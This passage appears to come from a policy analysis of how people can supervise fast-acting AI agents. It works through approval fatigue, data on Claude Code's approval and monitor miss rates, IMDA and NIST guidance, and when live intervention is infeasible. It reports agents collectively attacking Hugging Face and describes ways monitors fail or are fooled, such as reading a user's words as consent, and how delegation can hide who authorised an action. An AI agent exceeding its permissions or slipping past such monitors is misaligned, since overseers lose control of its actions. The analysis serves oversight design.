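AESIA similarly has the provider build the forced-error mode and the deployer use it before launch and in training. A standard written mainly for providers could require this mode even though it can't ensure that anyone uses it.

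It could also require the provider to publish the conditions of its own test. If recruits had a hit rate of 80% with four minutes per file, a customer that allows 2.4 minutes would know that the figure doesn't apply to its clerks. A council with two clerks will never have 59 participants, but the provider could pool results from many such customers if they all used comparable test files.

Offices will be tempted to use the scores mainly to judge staff. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results on planted images, and Buser and colleagues report that EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. Extra training is reasonable if one clerk does much worse than colleagues with the same workload. If everyone's hit rate falls in the last two hours of the day, the office should cut the caseload.

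## Supervising AI agents that act faster than people can review

An AI agent may take hundreds of small actions to complete a task, with no obvious point at which its overseer should check them. A clerk who reviews recommendations, by contrast, decides on each one before a letter goes out.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its recommendation system with an agent that requests missing documents, looks up an applicant's earnings, updates the records, calculates the award and sends the letter. If the agent looks up somebody else with the same name, every later step can be correct and the award will still be wrong. A clerk who checks the calculation won't find the error. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

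The agent may also delegate work to other agents, which can hide who authorised an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes this problem in the company's programming agent, Claude Code. When Claude Code delegates a task, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's instructions would normally appear, so a task that no user asked for can look fully authorised.

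Agents can also work against each other. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while another agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. A reviewer who looked at only one of these agents might find nothing wrong with it.

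An agent can complete a series of actions in less time than a person needs to read one file. IMDA warns that this speed makes it hard to stop an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that asking people to watch agents continuously can lead to automation bias and alert fatigue.

### How people use approval requests

The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust it to work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings.

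People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the company concedes that these users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruptions aren't evidence that users caught dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

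In data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, but a high approval rate doesn't prove that they review carelessly. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect overseer would approve 97 of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they evidently object to some things, although plans may be wrong or unwelcome more often than single actions.

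Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a planted request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other requests. An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

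The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a programmer risking their own files. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the monitor in this experiment, and it published the results to explain why it was making the monitor the default. Still, a hit rate of 13.6% is so low that these weaknesses would have to skew the result a great deal for approving actions one by one to look safe.

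### One overseer and ten agents

Suppose the clerk supervises ten agents, each of which asks for approval every five minutes. She receives 120 requests an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each if she does nothing else. At that rate, she gets 20 requests every ten minutes, twice the usual threshold for an alarm flood in a control room.

In those 30 seconds, she has to work out which agent is asking, what it has done since its last request and whether its next action makes sense. If she needs the 2.4 minutes she used to have for each file, she can handle 25 requests an hour, enough for two agents. With ten agents, she will have seen 50 requests after 25 minutes, and Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty after their first 50 requests.

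Letting requests wait isn't much of a solution. An agent that needs approval does nothing until the reviewer answers, and the office bought the agents to save time. A manager who sees eight idle agents will probably tell her to approve faster.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations.

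At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work, to read 70,000 messages. A team working around the clock could have kept up at that pace. However, ten seconds is hardly enough to understand a message, let alone how it relates to thousands of others, and the count leaves out everything else the agents did.

### Asking only about consequential actions

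Agents can reduce the load on reviewers by requesting approval only for actions that matter. IMDA recommends checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and suggests that users could add their own, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its customer data were irreversible. At that share, the clerk's 120 requests an hour would fall to about one. The benefits office couldn't expect such a large reduction, because nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data were software engineering, while payments and refusal letters would make up a much larger share of the office's work.

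A case study in IMDA's framework shows where one company drew the lines. Dayos, which sells business automation software, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts once the employee confirms, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
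| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People only |

The overseer then has to judge a few important requests properly. IMDA advises keeping each request short and making the risk clear. For high-risk actions, it suggests that the overseer could be required to write down a reason before approving or rejecting. Asking for a reason in both cases avoids making rejection the harder option.

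This approach can fail if the mistake happens before the checkpoint. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent produces a false inventory figure, which later leads to an order that is far too large or too small. The person who approves the order may see nothing unusual unless the approval request also shows where the figure came from. After an hour without a request, the reviewer may also have little idea what the agent has been doing. Actions that look harmless separately can also be serious together, such as copying a client list into a folder and later sharing the folder.

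### Limiting what an agent can do

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when no one is watching. An agent that can read a database but not write to it can't corrupt the data, however fast it works. IMDA prefers limits built into the software to limits written into the agent's instructions, which the agent might not follow.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, describes in the framework how it limits its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Hardware then blocks anything outside these limits. This lets the director make the main decision when there is no hurry.

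Limits on an agent's actions can't stop mistakes that stay within them. A payroll agent could swap two employees' salaries without changing the total, so a cap on the total transfer wouldn't prevent the error. Somebody still has to check the individual payments or respond when an employee complains.

People loosen limits that get in their way. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An office that relies on limits therefore has to decide who may change them, and it should probably not be the person whose work they slow down.

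### Using a monitor to check the agent

The monitor in Claude Code is an AI model that checks the agent's riskier actions before they take effect. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the result. A fast first check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second check re-examines whatever the first one blocked.

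In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The tests included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A benefits agent could make the same mistake if a clerk wrote "sort out this overpayment" and the agent demanded the money back from the family.

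If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then handles the cases the software could not resolve. Somebody should also recheck a sample of the actions the monitor allowed, because its misses don't produce an alert.

The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that routine human approval adds little to a monitor. The monitor let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers were answering a stream of routine requests. A person who received three well-explained alerts a day might do much better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

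A monitor can also make the overseer less careful, because she may assume that no alert means no problem. An agent and a monitor built on similar AI models may share some blind spots.

Attackers will also look for gaps in the monitor. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it. The monitor's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

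The blogger Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. Anthropic recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Making actions reversible

A late review still helps if someone can undo the action. The benefits agent could keep the old version of every record it changes and hold its letters and payments until the evening. The clerk could then spend the afternoon checking the most important ones instead of answering a request every 30 seconds.

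A reviewer would still have to notice a mistake in time. Dayos audits its automatic IT actions every two weeks, so the agent could repeat an error for days before the reviewer found it. Dayos says in the IMDA framework that errors in these actions do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. But the actions include access requests. If the agent gives the wrong employee access to a salary file, an engineer can withdraw the access, but the employee may already have read the file.

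Mistakes also become harder to undo as later actions build on them. Correcting a wrong earnings figure takes the clerk a minute, but if the agent has already used that figure to cut three household members' awards and notify the housing office, she has to find and correct those actions as well.

### What standards and official bodies offer so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The announcement doesn't discuss when a person should approve an action or how they could intervene.

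NIST came closer to the subject in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in which Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. The principles also call for people to become involved as the stakes rise.

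Giving each agent its own identity would greatly help an overseer, because agents often use shared or borrowed login details, which can make it impossible to tell which agent acted and for whom. However, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles.

In the same month, NIST and two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that the practices are for agents working on long tasks with limited human supervision. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down unwanted behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue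 AI Incident Response Practices*. They are aimed at organisations that develop and test agents, so they offer little to a benefits office that buys one.

Singapore's framework gives more guidance on the human overseer. Computer Weekly reported the launch of the first version in January 2026, and IMDA published an expanded version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. It also recommends blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

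IMDA sets no thresholds for these measures, and the office would still need planted errors to distinguish a careful overseer with a good agent from a careless overseer with a bad one. The rule on unreachable approvers is much easier to check, because an inspector can ask the clerk to ignore a request and see whether the agent goes ahead.

No ISO/IEC or European standard specifically on supervising agents appears to be public. ISO and IEC's AI committee has so far planned only to identify possible projects on agents. Its guidance on human oversight applies to AI systems in general, and the European draft covers agents only if they count as high-risk.

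### When nobody can intervene in time

The European draft has a heading for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. If the clause permits other measures in those cases, it could be a sound exception or a serious gap.

The argument for an exception is that some systems have to act before a person can decide what to do. A car that brakes for a child can't wait for approval, and an overseer who could never react in time would only be there to take the blame. An exception would let the provider focus on measures that might work, such as better sensors or strict limits.

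Anthropic makes a related argument against rules that require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily improving safety, and would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports its claim about approvals.

The argument against an exception is that oversight is often infeasible only because of how people chose to design or use the agents. The clerk who can't properly supervise ten agents may be able to supervise two. A provider could design an agent that sends each letter the moment it is written, and then claim that nobody can stop the letters in time. An exception would reward the arrangements that most need oversight, because an office would have a stronger claim to it the more agents it used and the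 faster they worked.

A standard could separate these cases by whether slowing the system down would cause the kind of harm the system is meant to prevent. Braking late causes collisions, so an exception makes sense for the car. Holding a refusal letter until the evening does little harm, so the benefits agent shouldn't qualify. A system that blocks suspicious bank payments has to act within seconds, but an employee can review the block an hour later and release the money. The exception should therefore excuse the bank from live intervention but not from the later review.

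A provider that relies on the exception should also have to state how much harm the system could do before a person stopped it. Suppose the benefits agent makes ten payments a minute of up to 300 euros each, and the clerk needs five minutes after an alert to understand the problem and stop the agent. In that time, it could make 50 wrong payments worth up to 15,000 euros. If the provider limits the agent to two payments a minute, the maximum falls to 3,000 euros. If the office holds every payment for an hour, the clerk can still cancel all of them.

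An inspector could check the payment rate, the limit and the holding period in the software, and time the clerk in a drill. The exception would be reasonable under these conditions, but without them a provider could use it to avoid oversight just because it is expensive. The calculation starts from the alert, so it doesn't cover errors that the monitor misses. For those, the provider would need a cap on how much the agent can pay out in total before someone has checked a sample of its payments.
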